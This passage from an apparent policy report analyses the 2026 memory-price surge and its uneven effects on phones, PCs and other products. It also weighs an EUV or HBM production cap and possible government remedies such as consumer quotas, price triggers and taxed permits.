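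Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their cost. If memory rises from $4 to $12 a gigabyte, a $150 phone with 4 gigabytes costs $32 more to make, or 21% of its price. A $1,000 phone with 12 gigabytes costs $96 more, or about 10%. The maker of the expensive phone can cover some of the increase from its profit, but the maker of the cheap one may have no profit to use. Counterpoint expects buyers in emerging markets to be the most exposed.

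Phone makers have begun to resist higher memory prices. According to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, they accepted almost any price that suppliers quoted in the first half of 2026, but in the third quarter negotiations became a "tug of war" and the price increase narrowed to about 8% to 13%. TrendForce doesn't expect prices to fall, because suppliers are still moving capacity to servers and HBM.

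PC makers are less able to refuse higher prices. TrendForce expects PC memory prices to rise by 13% to 18% in the last quarter of 2026, even as notebook shipments fall by 9% after a 14% fall in the third quarter (24/7 Wall St., *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses*, 2026). Together, the two falls would cut shipments by about 22% in half a year.

People who build their own PCs pay the full increase directly. Burke and colleagues found that the average 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost 363% more in September 2026 than a year earlier. Kits of 64 gigabytes had gone from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. Such a kit contains 32 chips of 16 gigabits, which at the September contract price would cost

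32 × $48 = $1,536,

more than the finished kit. The same was true in 2025, when the chips came to about $278. Module makers must therefore pay somewhat less than the quoted contract price, but the kits and the chips have risen by about the same factor.

Other products have also become more expensive. Microsoft raised the price of Xbox consoles by $100 or $150 in August 2026 and said it expected memory and storage costs to double again by autumn 2027. Apple raised prices on most of its Macs and iPads. A TechInsights executive told the New York Times that some MRI machines might not get made. Hospitals could probably afford the extra cost of the chips, but a company that needs only a few thousand is a minor customer to a memory maker with multi-year orders from cloud companies.

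The top estimate for a ban on new EUV deliveries is a loss of 85,000 wafers a month. Over a year, that is roughly 3.6 billion gigabytes, or the memory in 450 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. The real effect on phones would be far smaller because other buyers would share the loss and phone makers would fit less memory. But phones use a small enough share of the world's DRAM that a modest cut in supply could still do the phone market a lot of harm if large server customers were protected from it.

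### What memory makers would gain or lose

When elasticity is below 1, a manufacturer that sells less memory earns more from it. Revenue changes by

(new supply ÷ old supply)^(1 − 1 ÷ elasticity).

A 5% loss of supply would raise DRAM revenue by 5% at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and by 23% at 0.2. DRAM revenue is now running at about $800 billion a year, so buyers would pay $42 billion to $180 billion more each year for 5% less memory. That money would go mainly to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which are already making record profits. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 107.4 trillion won, or about $80 billion, although its phone division made a loss. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three companies will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

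An HBM cap would have the opposite effect. Cutting HBM output by a quarter would increase the supply of ordinary memory by 7%. Revenue from ordinary memory would then fall by 7% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, or by 24% if it is 0.2. Memory makers would also lose some HBM sales. They therefore have a financial reason to oppose an HBM cap and to tolerate an EUV cap, as long as it treats all three companies alike. Micron would do best under an EUV cap because it needs the fewest EUV passes.

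Several American lawsuits accuse the three companies of deliberately restricting supply. According to TrendForce, the newest suit alleges that they jointly cut DDR3 and DDR4 output and used the move to HBM as a justification. Tom's Hardware considers the case weak because each company had an ordinary business reason for what it did. An EUV cap would restrict supply in a similar way by law, without any agreement among the companies.

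### Could governments protect ordinary buyers?

CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that in June 2026 US trade associations for telecommunications companies, carmakers, medical device makers, retailers and others asked the Trump administration to address the memory shortage. Nobody appears to have designed a remedy for the price effects of a cap, but governments could adapt tools they have used in other shortages.

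**Reserve memory for consumer products.** Governments could require each manufacturer to sell as many bits to phone and PC makers as it did the year before. If those products use 40% of ordinary DRAM and an EUV cap removes 5% of the total, the other buyers would lose

5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8% of their supply.

Their price would rise by 19% at an elasticity of 0.5 or 55% at 0.2, while phone makers' prices stayed about the same. A gap that large would encourage phone companies to resell their allocation, since servers also use LPDDR. Japan's grey market shows how strong the incentive would be. To prevent resale, governments would need something like MITI's registers of buyers and certificates of origin. AI companies would also fight the quota. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM is in personal computers, though he later said that people had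 taken the remark out of context.

The cap should be phased in to give memory makers time to develop DUV versions of their newest nodes and phone makers time to redesign their products. The objection is that companies would use the time to buy scanners. At ASML's expected output, two years' notice would add around 150 machines, at least half the number now installed. A cap on exposures avoids this problem because buying more scanners would not allow more exposures. For an HBM cap, notice beyond the three months needed to finish wafers already in production would mostly let HBM makers stockpile equipment.

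A price ceiling on phone and PC memory would lead manufacturers to make less of it and more server memory, unless governments also set production quantities. Price ceilings in long-term contracts have already had a similar effect by shifting price increases onto buyers without such ceilings.

Governments could stop manufacturers from committing more than, say, half of their output to long-term contracts. That would spread any loss over more buyers, but cloud companies could still outbid phone makers for the rest. Manufacturers would also lose some of the guaranteed orders that make it safer to build new factories, which cost $15 billion to $20 billion each.

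A regulator could **release more supply when prices rise** by allowing extra EUV passes whenever contract prices exceeded a set level. The cap would then have the least effect when AI demand was strongest, which is when its supporters would most want it to work. In 2026, almost any trigger based on earlier prices would have suspended the cap for the whole year. Manufacturers could also hold back shipments to push prices up to the trigger, and the regulator would need better price data than Flamm had in 1990.

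Governments could tax the gains from a cap by selling permits for EUV passes, then give the money to households or to small buyers such as hospitals. Compensation would work better than a quota for people who can still find a phone but have to pay more for it. It wouldn't help a company that can't get chips at any price. It would also need an international deal, because South Korea would collect most of the money, from Samsung and SK hynix, while most of the people paying the higher prices live elsewhere.
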